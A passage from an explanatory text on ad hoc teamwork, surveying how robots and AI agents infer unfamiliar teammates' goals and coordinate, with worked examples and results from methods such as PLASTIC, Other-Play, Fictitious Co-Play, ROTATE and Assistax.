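P(A | steps) / P(B | steps) = [P(steps | A) / P(steps | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

To fill in the middle term, the robot calculates how good each action would be for an agent with goal A and for one with goal B, then converts these values into probabilities with the noisily rational model. Researchers call this Bayesian inverse planning.

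Let A be the ball and B the open space, in opposite directions from the teammate and equally likely at first. Suppose that a step towards its goal is worth one unit more to the teammate than a step the other way. A teammate with goal A then steps towards the ball with probability e^β/(e^β + 1), and a teammate with goal B does so with probability 1/(e^β + 1). Each step towards the ball therefore multiplies the odds of A by the ratio of these probabilities, e^β. With β = 1, the probability of A rises to 73% after one step, 88% after two and 95% after three. With β = 3, it reaches 95% after one step. In both cases, the first step takes the probability past the 2/3 the robot needs.

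The robot has to get β roughly right. If it assumes 3 and the teammate's true value is 1, the teammate's first step goes the wrong way 27% of the time, and the robot is then 95% sure of the wrong goal. The opposite mistake does less harm here. A robot that assumes 1 for a teammate with β = 3 usually identifies the right goal, only two steps later than it could have.

### Joining a team of strangers

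Teammates can share a goal but pursue it in different ways. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, illustrate this with a cyclist who falls and is badly hurt in a park. Several strangers, some with no common language, run over to help. They all have the same goal, but nobody knows who has a phone, who can give first aid or who runs fastest. Stone and colleagues challenged researchers to build an agent that could join such a group and be useful, a problem they called ad hoc teamwork.

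They also proposed a way to compare two agents as teammates. The tester draws a random team from a pool of agents that are competent at some task, then replaces one member with each of the two agents in turn. After many draws, the agent whose teams have the higher total score is the better teammate for that pool. The result applies only to that pool, because an agent that does well among cautious teammates may do badly among reckless ones.

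Mirsky and colleagues list three assumptions that define the problem. The agents have had no chance to train together or agree on roles. The newcomer can influence what its teammates do but can't change their policies. All of the agents share a common objective, although some may have side aims that don't conflict with it. The newcomer therefore already knows much of what an inverse game has to work out, but is uncertain how its teammates will behave.

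The robot can update its belief about a teammate's type as it did for goals, except that each type is a candidate policy and so directly gives the probability of the observed action. Types can come from a programmer, records of past teammates or simulated training. Mirsky and colleagues report that more recent methods train a neural network to summarise a partner's behaviour as numbers instead of choosing a type from a list.

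### PLASTIC in half-field soccer

*Making Friends on the Fly* (Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2017) presents PLASTIC, a method that lets an agent reuse what it learned from earlier teammates. It has two versions. PLASTIC-Model learns to predict the actions of each type of past teammate and uses those predictions to plan. PLASTIC-Policy learns a full policy for playing with each past team, then uses the policy for the team most like the current one.

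Copying teammates also copies their weaknesses, so a newcomer may do better by planning around their behavior. Barrett and colleagues tested both approaches in a pursuit game where four predators have to surround a randomly moving prey on a grid. With one kind of teammate whose rule the newcomer already knew, copying led to 6.12 captures in 500 steps on a 20 × 20 grid, while planning with that rule led to 15.07. The planner simulates many possible continuations of the game. When it is unsure of its teammates' type, it draws one type from its belief for each simulation and keeps it until that simulation ends, because switching partway could lead to situations that no type would produce.

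Updating the belief needs some care. A model learned from data may give zero probability to something the teammate then does, and Bayes' rule would rule that model out forever after a single surprise. PLASTIC instead multiplies each type's weight by

1 − η(1 − P(action | type))

and rescales the weights to add up to 1. In the soccer tests, η was 0.1. A type that gave the observed action no chance at all keeps 90% of its weight before rescaling, while a type that guesses evenly among five actions keeps 92%. One mistake therefore hardly matters. The price is speed: with β = 1, this rule would need about 60 steps towards the ball to reach the 95% that Bayes' rule reaches in three.

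Barrett and colleagues say that informal tests favoured the softer rule, and that it is guaranteed to converge to the true type if that type is in the set. This is right for a teammate that always acts the same way in the same situation, but it can fail for one that acts partly at random. For example, if a teammate steps towards the ball 73% of the time, a type that predicts exactly this has an average loss, 1 − P, of 0.39, while a type that predicts a step towards the ball every time has an average loss of only 0.27. The overconfident type therefore ends up with more weight. The best reply to both types is probably the same here, but the weights are not reliable as probabilities.

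The soccer tests used a simulator from RoboCup, an annual robot soccer competition. In half-field offence, the attackers have 50 seconds to score before the defenders win the ball or the ball leaves the defenders' half. One version has two attackers against two defenders, and the full version has four against five. The agent's teammates came from seven programs. Six were entries to the 2013 competition, and the seventh was a code base that many entrants build on. The agent played 100,000 episodes with each team and learned a policy for each. To recognise a team later, it found the most similar situation in its records of each team and compared what had happened next with what it was seeing now.

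Barrett and colleagues compared PLASTIC-Policy with four alternatives. One agent was told which team it had joined, and another picked one of the seven policies at random. A third used a single policy learned from all the teams' data combined. The fourth was a bandit, a method that tries the policies and gradually favours those that score most often.

| Version | Single combined policy | Bandit, after long practice | Episodes before the bandit matched or passed the single policy |
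|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 2 | 38.2% | 41.8% (about 10,000 episodes) | 1,750 |
| 4 against 5 | 35.0% | 35.7% (about 20,000 episodes) | 12,000 |

PLASTIC-Policy's scoring rates appear only as curves, which rise within a few episodes to about the rate of an agent given its team's identity. In the full game, PLASTIC-Policy did significantly better than both the single policy and the bandit from the third episode on. The bandit is slow because it learns only from whether an episode ended in a goal, and distinguishing a scoring rate of 35% from one of 38% takes roughly 2,000 episodes per policy. PLASTIC learns faster because it updates after every action, and teams differ more in how they move than in how often they score.

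The gains are modest, however. The plotted rates of all five methods lie within about ten percentage points of each other in the small game and about eight in the full game. Recognition was also slower than expected from the arithmetic. The correct team ranked first 90% of the time after five episodes, which is up to four minutes of play. In the small game, the correct team's probability took more than 15 episodes to pass 90%. PLASTIC could do well before then because it only had to rank the teams correctly.

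The agent had already learned policies for all seven teams, although the abstract calls them previously unknown. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can quickly recognise a team it has met before, but not how it would play with a new one.

### When the robot sees only part of the field

PLASTIC's soccer agent used exact positions for every player, but a real robot can't see teammates who are behind other players or outside its camera's view. In principle, the robot can still apply Bayes' rule by summing the probabilities of everything it might have missed. For each hypothesis, the sum covers pairs of states, one before the latest action and one after. A world with 970,200 states has nearly a trillion such pairs, although most are impossible.

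*RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum with a neural network. While the agent practises with each known team on each known task, it records its own actions and what it sees, and labels each record with the team and task. The network learns to predict the label from the record. Because the network has a memory, it can revise its prediction at every step of a new encounter. The method doesn't require the full state or the teammates' actions, even in training.

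The agent has a policy for each combination of team and task, and it mixes them in proportion to its belief. Mixing is simple but not always the best reply. At the loose ball with a belief of 73%, always covering has an expected value of 0.46, while covering 73% of the time and going for the ball the rest of the time has an expected value of 0.41.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method in two grid games, a pursuit game and a foraging game in which agents collect food together. The agent could see only a 5 × 5 area around itself. Teams differed in how they chose and approached targets, and tasks differed in the side from which each agent had to approach. The table gives the average number of steps to finish on the larger, 10 × 10 grid for the version of the method whose policies were trained without a model of the world.

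| Game, and what the agent had to identify | Original teammate | Agent told the answer | RecBayes | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, team | 11.48 | 15.65 | 19.27 | 230.22 |
| Foraging, task | 9.34 | 33.67 | 66.53 | 411.84 |
| Foraging, both | 10.27 | 26.69 | 37.43 | 338.96 |
| Pursuit, team | 42.23 | 31.75 | 32.71 | 271.11 |
| Pursuit, task | 12.11 | 17.52 | 78.65 | 457.65 |
| Pursuit, both | 25.02 | 25.0 | 26.29 | 353.03 |

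Ribeiro and colleagues rescale these results so that random moves score 0 and the original teammate scores 1, and call anything above 0.9 near-optimal. By that standard, this version was near-optimal in 10 of 12 settings across both grid sizes, and a version with model-based policies was near-optimal in 11. But because random moves are so slow, an agent can score high on this scale and still be much slower than the original teammate. In the pursuit game with an unknown task, the agent scored 0.85 while taking more than six times as many steps as the teammate it replaced.

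The comparison with the agent that was told the answer is more informative. In pursuit, not knowing the team barely increased the number of steps, while not knowing the task more than quadrupled it. Yet the network identified tasks more easily than teams. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that certainty about the task matters more for performance, which makes sense if an agent on the wrong side of a target is in the way. The results also varied widely. When the task was unknown in pursuit, the standard deviation was 186 steps, so a few very long episodes probably account for much of the average. Like PLASTIC's soccer agent, RecBayes chooses among teams it already knows, and Ribeiro and colleagues leave unfamiliar teams out of scope.

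### What the partner believes about the robot

So far, the robot has treated its teammate as having a fixed goal or policy. Now suppose the teammate is an identical robot doing the same calculation. At the loose ball, each starts with a 50% belief that the other is going for it, at which going is worth 0.5 and covering is worth 0. Both take a step towards the ball. Each now believes with 73% probability that the other is going, so both turn back to cover. That step lowers both beliefs to 50%, and they set off for the ball again. They will keep switching together, like two people trying to pass each other in a corridor, until noise breaks the symmetry.

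The robots could avoid this if each took into account that the other was also forming a belief. Level-k reasoning is a simple way to do so. A level-0 agent ignores everyone else, a level-1 agent plays the best reply to a level-0 agent, and so on. In the gap example with g = θ = 1, a level-0 agent drives at 1, level 1 at 1/2, level 2 at 3/4 and level 3 at 5/8. The speeds approach the equilibrium of 2/3, but reasoning at a higher level doesn't always help. Two level-1 agents each have a cost of 0.5, which is below the equilibrium cost of 0.56, while two level-2 agents each have a cost of 0.625. A robot benefits from being exactly one level above its partner, which requires knowing the partner's level.

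Interactive POMDPs generalize this idea. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models how to choose actions when part of the situation is hidden. In the interactive version, the hidden part includes the other agents' beliefs. A robot may have beliefs about where the ball is, where its teammate thinks the ball is, and where its teammate thinks the robot thinks the ball is.

The computation required grows quickly with depth because, to predict a partner that plans, the robot must also solve that partner's planning problem. Suppose the robot has three teammates and considers five candidate models of each, for a total of 15. If each model includes beliefs over five candidate models of each of the other three agents, the second level adds 225 models and the third adds 3,375. The beliefs inside the models also change during the game, in response to observations the robot may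 not share. Designers therefore stop the nesting at a fixed depth and model the innermost agents as not reasoning about anyone else.

Mirsky and colleagues list nested beliefs among the early approaches to ad hoc teamwork, and note that most current methods are not designed for teammates that adapt. PLASTIC avoids the problem by assuming that teammates respond to the agent's current actions but never learn from them. This assumption is reasonable for the 2013 soccer programs, but it would be a poor one for a human who has noticed that the robot always gives way.

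### When the robot's objective is the human's

A robot that helps someone in a kitchen has no interests of its own to protect, so its designers can give it the person's objective, even though it doesn't yet know what that objective is. This is an assistance game. The human and the robot both receive the reward

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the situation, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a belief about it, learns from what the human does, and tries to maximise a reward that it cannot fully calculate.

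In this arrangement, the robot has a reason to ask questions. Suppose a woman walks across the kitchen, and the robot is unsure whether she is about to make tea or wash up. Helping with the right job is worth 1, helping with the wrong one is worth −1, and asking first reduces the payoff by 0.2. If q is the probability of the more likely job, guessing is worth 2q − 1 and asking is worth 0.8, so the robot should ask whenever q is below 90%. If her steps carry as much information as the teammate's did with β = 1, the robot should still ask after two steps, when q is 88%, but help without asking after three, when q is 95%. A robot with a fixed objective, such as washing as many cups as possible, would gain nothing from asking.

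The human also has a reason to make her intentions clear, because a robot that understands them sooner can help sooner. She might walk straight to the kettle instead of passing by the sink. Stone and colleagues describe a case with the roles reversed, from earlier work by Stone and Kraus. A teacher and a learner take turns choosing among three slot machines. The teacher knows the average payouts and can use any machine. The learner can use only the two worse ones, and always picks the one that has paid best so far. Say the averages are 10, 6 and 3, and bad luck has led the learner to avoid the middle machine. If one demonstration on that machine would change the learner's mind, the teacher gives up an average of 4 to provide it, and the learner gains an average of 3 in every later round. The demonstration therefore raises their expected combined payout if at least two rounds remain.

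Assistance games are hard to solve at realistic sizes. The robot's belief has to cover every objective the person might have, and there may be far too many to list. Ten dishes that can each go on any of five shelves give almost ten million possible arrangements. The robot also needs a model of how the person's actions depend on what she wants. If that model is wrong, the robot can become sure of the wrong objective and then stop asking, because it expects to learn nothing more. The shared reward removes conflict only between the robot and the person, so the game ignores a neighbour who wants the kitchen quiet unless the designers include the neighbour's interests or the person cares about them.

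### Language models as a source of hypotheses

In all these methods, the designers have to decide in advance which goals or types the robot will consider. A language model trained on a great deal of text about what people do, and in what order, could suggest possibilities the designers didn't think of. The robot could then test each suggestion against the partner's behaviour.

Dodampegama and Sridharan tried a limited version of this in *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), using a simulated household called VirtualHome. An agent and a simulated human did chores together without communicating. An outside program gave both of them one task at a time, such as making breakfast or setting up a desk. The language model GPT-4o mini predicted upcoming tasks, choosing from a fixed list, and a validator corrected its answer using records of earlier days.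 A logic-based planner then planned for the current task and the next one together. The system also predicted the human's next actions using small decision trees, which were first built from 1,000 examples and revised when their predictions failed.

Over 100 routines, the full system needed 26.8 steps on average. It took about 1.1 times as many steps without the action predictions, 1.3 times as many without the task predictions, and 1.4 times as many without either. In one example, the agent without action predictions kept reaching for the same cupcake, candy bar and cutlets as the human, and the routine took 34 steps instead of 28. When GPT-4o mini chose the agent's actions itself, the team needed 1.5 times as many steps, even though the researchers let it correct up to three errors per trial. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so this last result is weak evidence about what current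 models could do.

It isn't clear how much the language model contributed. In a separate test on 20 routines, its predictions without special prompting or the validator led to 1.21 times as many steps as the full system. Adding only the validator reduced this to 1.05. The validator uses the household's own history, and Dodampegama and Sridharan did not test whether that history could have predicted the next task without a language model. The human was simulated by a program with fixed preferences. Everyone knew the current task, so the agent was predicting later tasks and never had to infer its partner's hidden goal. The language model also gave a single ordered list with no probabilities, so the planner had no basis for deciding when to hedge.

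### When the true type is missing

The probabilities in a belief always add up to 1, even if every hypothesis is wrong. Suppose the teammate at the loose ball has neither goal and is equally likely to step towards the ball or the open space each time. With β = 1, the robot is at least 95% sure of one goal whenever the steps in one direction outnumber those in the other by three or more. After 25 steps, there is a 69% chance that the robot is this sure of a goal the teammate doesn't have.

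A robot can allow for a teammate that fits none of its known types by adding a "none of these" type that gives every action the same probability. Suppose 14 of the teammate's 25 steps went towards the ball and 11 towards the space. If the robot considers only those two goals, it assigns a 95% probability to the ball. If it includes the third type and starts with all three equally likely, the ball falls to 18% and "none of these" gets 81%. This shows that neither goal explains the teammate's behaviour well, but the robot still has to choose what to do. Barrett and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm, LCM, that falls back on a strategy with a guaranteed minimum payoff when no model fits. They add that this minimum is often low compared with what the team could achieve, and that complex tasks may not allow any such guarantee.

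A teammate can also change type partway through, which creates a similar problem. After ten steps in a row towards the ball, the odds are about 22,000 to 1, and it takes ten steps the other way to bring them back to even. Mirsky and colleagues describe methods that let the belief drift back towards its starting point. If the robot halves the logarithm of the odds before each update, one step the other way brings a settled belief back to even. But the robot can then never be more than 88% sure, however consistently the teammate behaves.

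How much a missing type matters depends on how close the remaining types are to it. Barrett and colleagues measured this in the pursuit game with 29 predator programs written by students who had been told nothing about ad hoc teamwork. They scored how well an agent predicted its teammates' actions, with 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than assuming all actions are equally likely. An agent with a learned model of every student program scored 0.301. Without the model of the program it was playing with, it predicted almost as well from its models of the others, scoring 0.280. An agent with only four hand-written types scored 0.098.

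The agent can also build a model of a new teammate during the encounter by combining a short record of that teammate's behavior with records of earlier teammates that resemble it. In the pursuit game, ten observed steps were enough to produce a useful model, and a hundred steps were not significantly better. The predators were all programs that students had written to catch the same prey under the same rules, so even an unfamiliar one was likely to resemble one the agent had already watched.

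## Training with many partners instead of naming their goals

A robot that has practised with enough different teammates may not need a list of teammate types, because almost anything a new teammate does will resemble something the robot has already dealt with. It can then learn a policy directly, without working out what each partner wants.

One reason to train with many partners is that hand-written models leave out a lot of behaviour. The simulated driver at Jain and colleagues' intersection heads for a destination, avoids hard acceleration and keeps a distance from other cars. Real drivers also hesitate, misjudge gaps and wave each other through. A designer could add a term for each of these habits, but the robot would then have to estimate more weights from the same few seconds of driving. In Barrett and colleagues' pursuit game, four hand-written types predicted teammates only about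 a third as well as models learned from other teammates did. A trained policy only has to link what its partner has done so far to a reply that tends to score well, without explaining the partner's behaviour or solving a game at every step.

In the loose-ball example, the team scores 1 if exactly one robot goes, 0 if both do and −1 if neither does. If a robot trains with many teammates, half of which go for the ball and half of which stay back, it can learn to use what it sees of their movement. Here it sees its teammate take one step before choosing. With β = 1, that step matches the teammate's goal 73% of the time. Always going for the ball earns an average of 0.5, and always covering earns 0. Covering when the teammate steps towards the ball, and going when it steps away, earns about 0.60. Reinforcement learning can find this rule by trial and error. A robot using Bayes' rule would behave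 the same way, but the trained robot doesn't calculate any probabilities.

The mix of training partners now serves as the prior. If 90% of them stayed back, always going for the ball would earn 0.9, while watching the teammate would earn only 0.49. The robot would learn to ignore its teammate, and would earn nothing with a teammate that always chases the ball.

### Private conventions

The easiest training partner to obtain is a copy of the agent itself. Self-play has produced programs with superhuman results in chess, Go and poker, where a strategy that no human would recognise does no harm. In cooperative games, however, copies can settle on habits that nobody else shares.

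Suppose two loose-ball robots train together and learn that the robot on the left takes the ball, while another pair learns that the robot on the right takes it. Each pair scores 1 every time. When a robot from one pair plays with a robot from the other, either both go for the ball or neither does, depending on where they start, and their average score is −0.5. A stranger is equally likely to have learned either rule, so the average score with strangers is 0.25.

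Agents can also share a convention because of how their code breaks ties. A learning program often has to choose between actions it values equally, and if every agent takes the first one on the list, their choices match even though none has learned to coordinate. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif and Atif, 2026) compared two ways of training a pair of predators to hunt two prey. The predators either learned separately or shared a table of values for their combined actions. On an 8 × 8 grid, which method did better depended on how the program broke ties, although both had already beaten random play.

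A high score after training together doesn't prove that teammates coordinate, either. One of the measures that Atif and Atif use takes the number of extra captures a trained pair makes compared with two random predators, then subtracts the extra captures each member makes with a random partner. Suppose that, in 100 steps, two random predators make 4 captures, a trained predator with a random partner makes 7, and the trained pair makes 10. The pair gains 6 and its members gain 3 each, so the measure is zero, and individual skill accounts for the pair's whole gain. In the experiment, predators with a shared table coordinated no more than those that learned separately, though one predator could catch prey alone, so the task gave them little need to coordinate. A soccer team that scores many goals after training together could likewise consist of players that are good on their own.

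### Other-Play

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem of private conventions with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one without talking, and they score 1 point if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. If they choose at random, they match one time in ten. Suppose a match on one lever scores only 0.9. Strangers who each pick one of the other nine at random score 1/9 on average, about 0.11, while two who both pick the odd one score 0.9. Self-play never settles on the 0.9 lever, because a pair that trains together can score 1 by agreeing on any of the others.

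Other-Play changes the training objective so that the agent does find the 0.9 lever. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest expected reward, J(π_1, π_2). Other-Play instead maximises

E_φ[J(π_1, φ(π_2))],

where φ is a relabelling of situations and actions that leaves the game unchanged. The algorithm draws φ at random from a set that the designers supply. In the lever game, φ can swap the nine equal levers but has to leave the 0.9 lever where it is. A policy that picks a particular 1-point lever therefore meets a partner that is equally likely to pick any of the nine, and earns 1/9. A policy that picks the 0.9 lever still earns 0.9. In practice, each agent sees its own randomly relabelled version of the game in every training episode.

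If each robot in the loose-ball task sees the pitch mirrored at random, the robots can't use left and right to decide who goes for the ball. Two copies of one policy choosing at the same time then do best when each goes two-thirds of the time, which gives an average score of 1/3. That is better than the 0.25 self-play robots average with strangers, but well below the score of 1 for a pair with a convention.

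Hu and colleagues tested the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and exchange hints about colour and number to play cards in the right order. Swapping the colours leaves the rules unchanged, so φ shuffles the colours. The researchers trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs, and compared the agents' scores when paired with their training partner and when paired with each other.

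| Training method | With training partner | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play agents were excellent with their training partners but almost useless when paired with each other. In one pairing, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard the first card", while its partner took it to mean "play the second card". Other-Play helped a great deal, but training the agents to predict whether a card was playable helped slightly more. Other-Play also left some private signals intact. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play the fifth card", a rule that shuffling the colours doesn't change.

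Twenty members of a board game club then played with an agent trained using both additions and with an earlier self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so those scores overstated how well it would do with people. One possible reason is that agents trained by the same algorithm share an architecture and so may have some implicit knowledge of one another, as Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*.

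Other-Play also removes an arbitrary choice only when a symmetry connects the options. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.9 and another gives 1.8 half the time. Both average 0.9, but no relabelling turns one into the other, so separately trained agents may still choose different levers. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) show that Other-Play is not optimal because it fails to break such ties consistently. They prove that a version with a tie-breaking rule is optimal, but object that this research set out to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

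### Practising with a population

An agent can also prepare for strangers by training with many different partners, but the result depends on how those partners learn. Hu and colleagues trained a population of agents in Hanabi and found that this did not lead to good scores with strangers. According to Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, agents that share a reward and keep playing with one another tend to end up playing the same way.

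In the first stage of their method, Fictitious Co-Play, 32 agents learn separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point. The researchers save each agent before training, when it reaches half its final score, and after training. In the second stage, a new agent trains with all 96 saved versions. These no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them. Because the 32 agents trained separately, they can have different conventions, and their earlier versions serve as less skilled partners without extra training.

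Strouse and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where two cooks earn a shared reward for each tomato soup they deliver. The table gives the average number of soups per game across five kitchens.

| Test partner | Full method | Only fully trained partners | Only fully trained partners, with varied network designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
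| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Leaving out the earlier versions reduced scores by more than a third with every kind of partner. Varying the network designs recovered part of this loss, but added nothing when the earlier versions were already in the pool. The drop with untrained partners is the least surprising, because agents trained with the full method had practised with partners of that kind.

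In the human study, 114 people recruited online each played 20 one-minute games with a series of agents and said after every two games which partner they preferred. On average, people delivered more soup with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with agents trained by self-play, in an interacting population, or with an imitation of human players. They also preferred it to all three. Participants spent little time moving, which would be unfamiliar to an agent trained only with experts. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck.

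Fictitious Co-Play beat training that used a small amount of human data, but this doesn't show that human data is unnecessary. The model of human play used in that training had learned from only half of a dataset of five recorded games per kitchen. Everyone in the study was also trying to deliver soup, the same goal the agents had trained on. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a known, fixed reward and does not infer people's preferences, so designers still have to specify the goal even though they no longer have to describe how a partner behaves.

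The number of training partners needed depends on how many conventions a stranger might follow. Suppose there are 50 equally likely conventions, and each training partner also follows one at random. A pool of 2 partners then includes the stranger's convention 4% of the time, a pool of 32 includes it 48%, and a pool of 150 includes it 95%. If no two partners shared a convention, 50 partners would cover all 50.

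Hui and colleagues tested how population size matters in one-step games where each player had 50 choices. With a population of two, every method scored well in self-play but much worse with separately trained agents. Their own method improved markedly with a larger population. To keep the computation manageable, they put all the partners into one network. The partners share most of its parameters, but each has a small module that chooses its actions. A term in the training objective pushes the modules to choose different actions in the same situation.

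### Generating the partners an agent handles badly

A pool built in advance may contain many partners that the agent already handles well and miss the few that it doesn't. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, generate new partners during training to find these weaknesses. A low team score is not a reliable sign of one, because some teammates score badly with everyone. ROTATE instead uses cooperative regret, which compares the agent with the best possible partner for the same teammate:

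regret = V(teammate, best partner) − V(teammate, agent),

where V is the team's expected score.

At the loose ball, the best partner scores 1 with a teammate that always goes and with one that always stays back. An agent that always goes has a regret of 0 with the teammate that stays back and 1 with the teammate that goes. If the agent has to choose before seeing anything, going two-thirds of the time keeps its regret to 2/3 with either teammate, the lowest worst case of any policy. Seeing one step first, with β = 1, lowers the worst case to 0.42, and seeing more steps lowers it further.

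ROTATE alternates between two training phases. It first fixes the agent's policy and trains new teammates to maximize the agent's regret. It then fixes the teammates and trains the agent to reduce its regret with them. ROTATE keeps every teammate it generates, so the agent can continue practising with earlier ones.

Maximising regret alone can produce saboteurs. A teammate can increase the agent's regret by playing well with its own partner and ruining the game for everyone else, which gives the agent little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore add λ times the teammate's score with its best partner to the objective. They prove that this score is then at least

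(λR_max + R_min)/(λ + 1),

where R_max is the highest score any teammate can reach with its best partner, and R_min is the lowest score any teammate can produce with the agent. For a loose-ball agent that always covers, these are 1 and −1. Setting λ to 1 guarantees a score of at least 0, and setting it to 3 guarantees at least 0.5.

A teammate could still play well from kick-off with its own partner but stand still in positions that only the agent gets into. Its score with its own partner would not drop, because that pair never reaches those positions. ROTATE prevents this by calculating regret and the competence term from all the states that come up in training, not just the starting ones.

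The competence requirement mainly excludes teammates nobody could succeed with, so an agent trained this way may be unprepared for a person who really is obstructive. It doesn't necessarily exclude clumsy teammates. The Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered 8.6 soups per game with untrained partners, so a capable cook can still do reasonably well beside one. Wang and colleagues report that ROTATE did significantly better than earlier methods with unseen teammates in Overcooked and a foraging game.

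### What a learned description of a partner contains

To adapt during an encounter, a policy needs some record of what its partner has done. Some researchers train a separate network to summarise the partner's behaviour as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained such a network, ToMnet, on the behaviour of agents in small grid worlds. One part turns an agent's past episodes into an embedding of that agent's character. Another summarises the current episode, and a third uses both summaries to predict the agent's next action and the objects it will take. The network never receives the agents' rewards. It learns from examples what agents are like, whereas inverse reinforcement learning starts with a model of a noisily rational planner and inverts it.

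In the simplest experiment, the agents had no goals. Each chose among five actions with its own fixed probabilities. In one population, most agents strongly favoured a single action, while in another their preferences were much weaker. After an agent has acted once, Bayes' rule gives a 96% probability that it will repeat the action if it comes from the first population, and 25% if it comes from the second. Networks trained on each population came close to these predictions, though nobody had programmed Bayes' rule into them. A network trained on one population and tested on the other predicted less well, as a Bayesian observer with the wrong prior would.

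Rabinowitz and colleagues then used agents that did have goals. ToMnet learned to infer those goals from a few episodes, and also learned that agents could have false beliefs about their surroundings. An embedding can carry information about goals, but training only requires it to help with prediction. If the robot never holds back during training, the same embedding can predict both a driver who likes to go slowly and one who is making room, and training doesn't require the network to distinguish them. Two cooks who both want to deliver soup may also get different embeddings because one walks faster. To find out what the embeddings represent, a researcher has to compare them across agents whose goals are known.

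A correctly inferred cost function also applies in unfamiliar situations, whereas a prediction network may fail in situations unlike those it was trained on.

ToMnet also had an easier task than a soccer robot. It watched one agent at a time, saw the whole grid and took no part in the action, so no agent reacted to it. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes ODITS, an earlier method for agents that do take part. ODITS trains two encoders, one with a global view and one with a local view, to produce similar summaries. Wang and colleagues object that such methods rely heavily on the teammates in the training data, so the agent may overlook new ones. Their own method retrieves recorded behaviour from memory and uses it to adjust the agent's policy, but it also uses a pool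 of training policies.

### Unseen partners in assistive tasks

Most of the tests so far used card games and grids. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a robot works with unfamiliar partners in simulated physical care. A robot arm with seven joints scratches a simulated person's itch, brushes their teeth, feeds them, washes their arm or lifts their weak arm. The person can help by moving an arm or their head. For each task, the researchers trained 630 simulated people with different disabilities and different preferences about how fast the robot should move, how hard it should press and how often it should break and renew contact.

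Training on this scale needs a fast simulator. A typical run takes about 20 minutes in Assistax and about 8.3 hours in an older simulator, although Hinckeldey and colleagues caution that the comparison is not controlled. At those speeds, 630 consecutive runs would take about nine days in Assistax and seven months in the older simulator.

For the main test, the robot trained with 5 of these people and was then tested with the other 625. To make the test hard, the researchers chose the five who cared most about the robot's speed. The robot did clearly worse with the new people, and almost all of the difference came from failing to satisfy their preferences rather than from failing at the task. For example, if one person prefers speeds of 0.06 to 0.14 metres per second, a robot that has learned to move at 0.10 earns the full reward for speed with that person, but almost none with someone who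 prefers 0.03 to 0.05.

The robot didn't have to infer the person's preferences, because its observations included seven numbers giving the person's preferred ranges and how much each one mattered. With only five examples, it had little chance to learn how its behaviour should change with those numbers. Giving a trained policy a partner's preferences is therefore not enough if it hasn't been trained with people who want similar things. The gap shrank considerably when the robot trained with more people, or when the researchers drew the training and test groups at random from the same population.

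The robot's policy also had no memory, so it could respond to a person's current movements but could not learn their habits during an episode. A policy with memory might have adapted better, but it would still have needed practice with a wider range of preferences. The people were also trained policies, which Hinckeldey and colleagues acknowledge don't capture the full complexity of human behaviour.

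## Agreeing on roles in advance, as robot soccer teams do

Two robots that run the same program can coordinate without learning anything about each other. Suppose both robots at the loose ball follow this rule: the closer robot takes the ball, with ties going to the lower-numbered robot, and the other covers the space behind. Each robot applies the rule to both of them, so it can work out its teammate's role as well as its own. The team then scores 1 every time, compared with an average of about 0.60 for a robot that had trained with a mix of partners and watched its teammate take one step.

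The rule works only if both robots reach the same answer, but their data can differ slightly. An error of 10 cm in each measurement doesn't change which robot is closer if they are 2 m and 4 m from the ball, but if they are 2.00 m and 2.05 m away, each may conclude that it is closer, or each may conclude that its teammate is. Designers therefore have to keep the robots' data similar and limit the harm when the robots still disagree.

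### From negotiation to locker-room agreements

Early theories of teamwork had agents reach agreement while they worked. In Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's theory of joint intentions, team members commit to an action together and agree to tell one another if they cannot do their part. Barbara Grosz's work on SharedPlans describes how a group builds a common plan and divides it among its members. Stone and Veloso (1999) pointed out in *Task Decomposition, Dynamic Role Assignment, and Low-Bandwidth Communication for Real-Time Strategic Teamwork* that both approaches need agents that can negotiate to start a plan. Negotiation suits a convoy of vehicles, which takes far longer to reach its destination than to organise, but a soccer player can't stop to negotiate.

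The soccer simulator of the time made communication especially slow. All 22 players shared one channel, and each could hear at most one message every 0.2 seconds. When a player asked its ten teammates where they were and they all answered at once, it heard only one reply. When they took turns, it heard about eight, but the last took up to 2.6 seconds to arrive.

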